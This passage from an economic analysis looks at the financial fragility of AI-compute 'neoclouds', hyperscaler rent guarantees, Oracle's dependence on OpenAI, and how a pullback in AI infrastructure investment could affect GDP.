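Neoclouds depend on renting out their machines. Suppose a neocloud borrows 90% of the cost of its equipment, as the Hyperion venture did for its site, and has a 50% operating cash margin. If revenue permanently falls by 5% and running costs stay the same, the cash left after those costs falls by 10%. The equipment is then worth 10% less, so the owners lose their entire 10% stake.

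Gartner predicts that over 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. It argues that most providers will not recover their investment before newer chips replace the current generation. It forecasts that spending on rented AI computing will grow only from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. The 2027 figure looks low, since OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year from 2027. Either Gartner counts such contracts elsewhere, or it doubts that OpenAI will pay in full.

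A neocloud can lose its independence without going bankrupt if a larger company buys it. The new owner would probably keep the machines running, and it could charge less for their use if it had bought them cheaply. Other owners would then have to match its prices.

Hyperscalers would bear some neocloud losses through guarantees. Alphabet has guaranteed $48.0 billion of other companies' data center rent, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and has promised another $27.7 billion, according to Sean's *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (2026). Paying all of it would equal about four and a half months of Alphabet's capex. In return, Alphabet would take over the data centers.

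Oracle is more vulnerable than the other hyperscalers because it relies so heavily on OpenAI. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave was down 8%, Oracle 6% and Nvidia 3% during trading on October 8, after the report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought. One day's prices are weak evidence, but the order fits how much each company depends on a few AI customers.

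### The cost of building less

Van Nieuwerburgh points out that existing data centers could become more valuable if companies built fewer new ones to compete with them. Landlords might not benefit, though, because hyperscalers with spare capacity could move work from leased buildings into their own.

The cuts would also reduce sales for chipmakers and builders. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. In January 2026 they judged the risks from AI to be moderate, partly because investment in data centers and chip factories was only about 1% of American GDP in mid-2025. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was projecting that AI infrastructure investment would average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 through 2032. If investment stopped at that level, the economy would lose far more spending than it would have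 in mid-2025.
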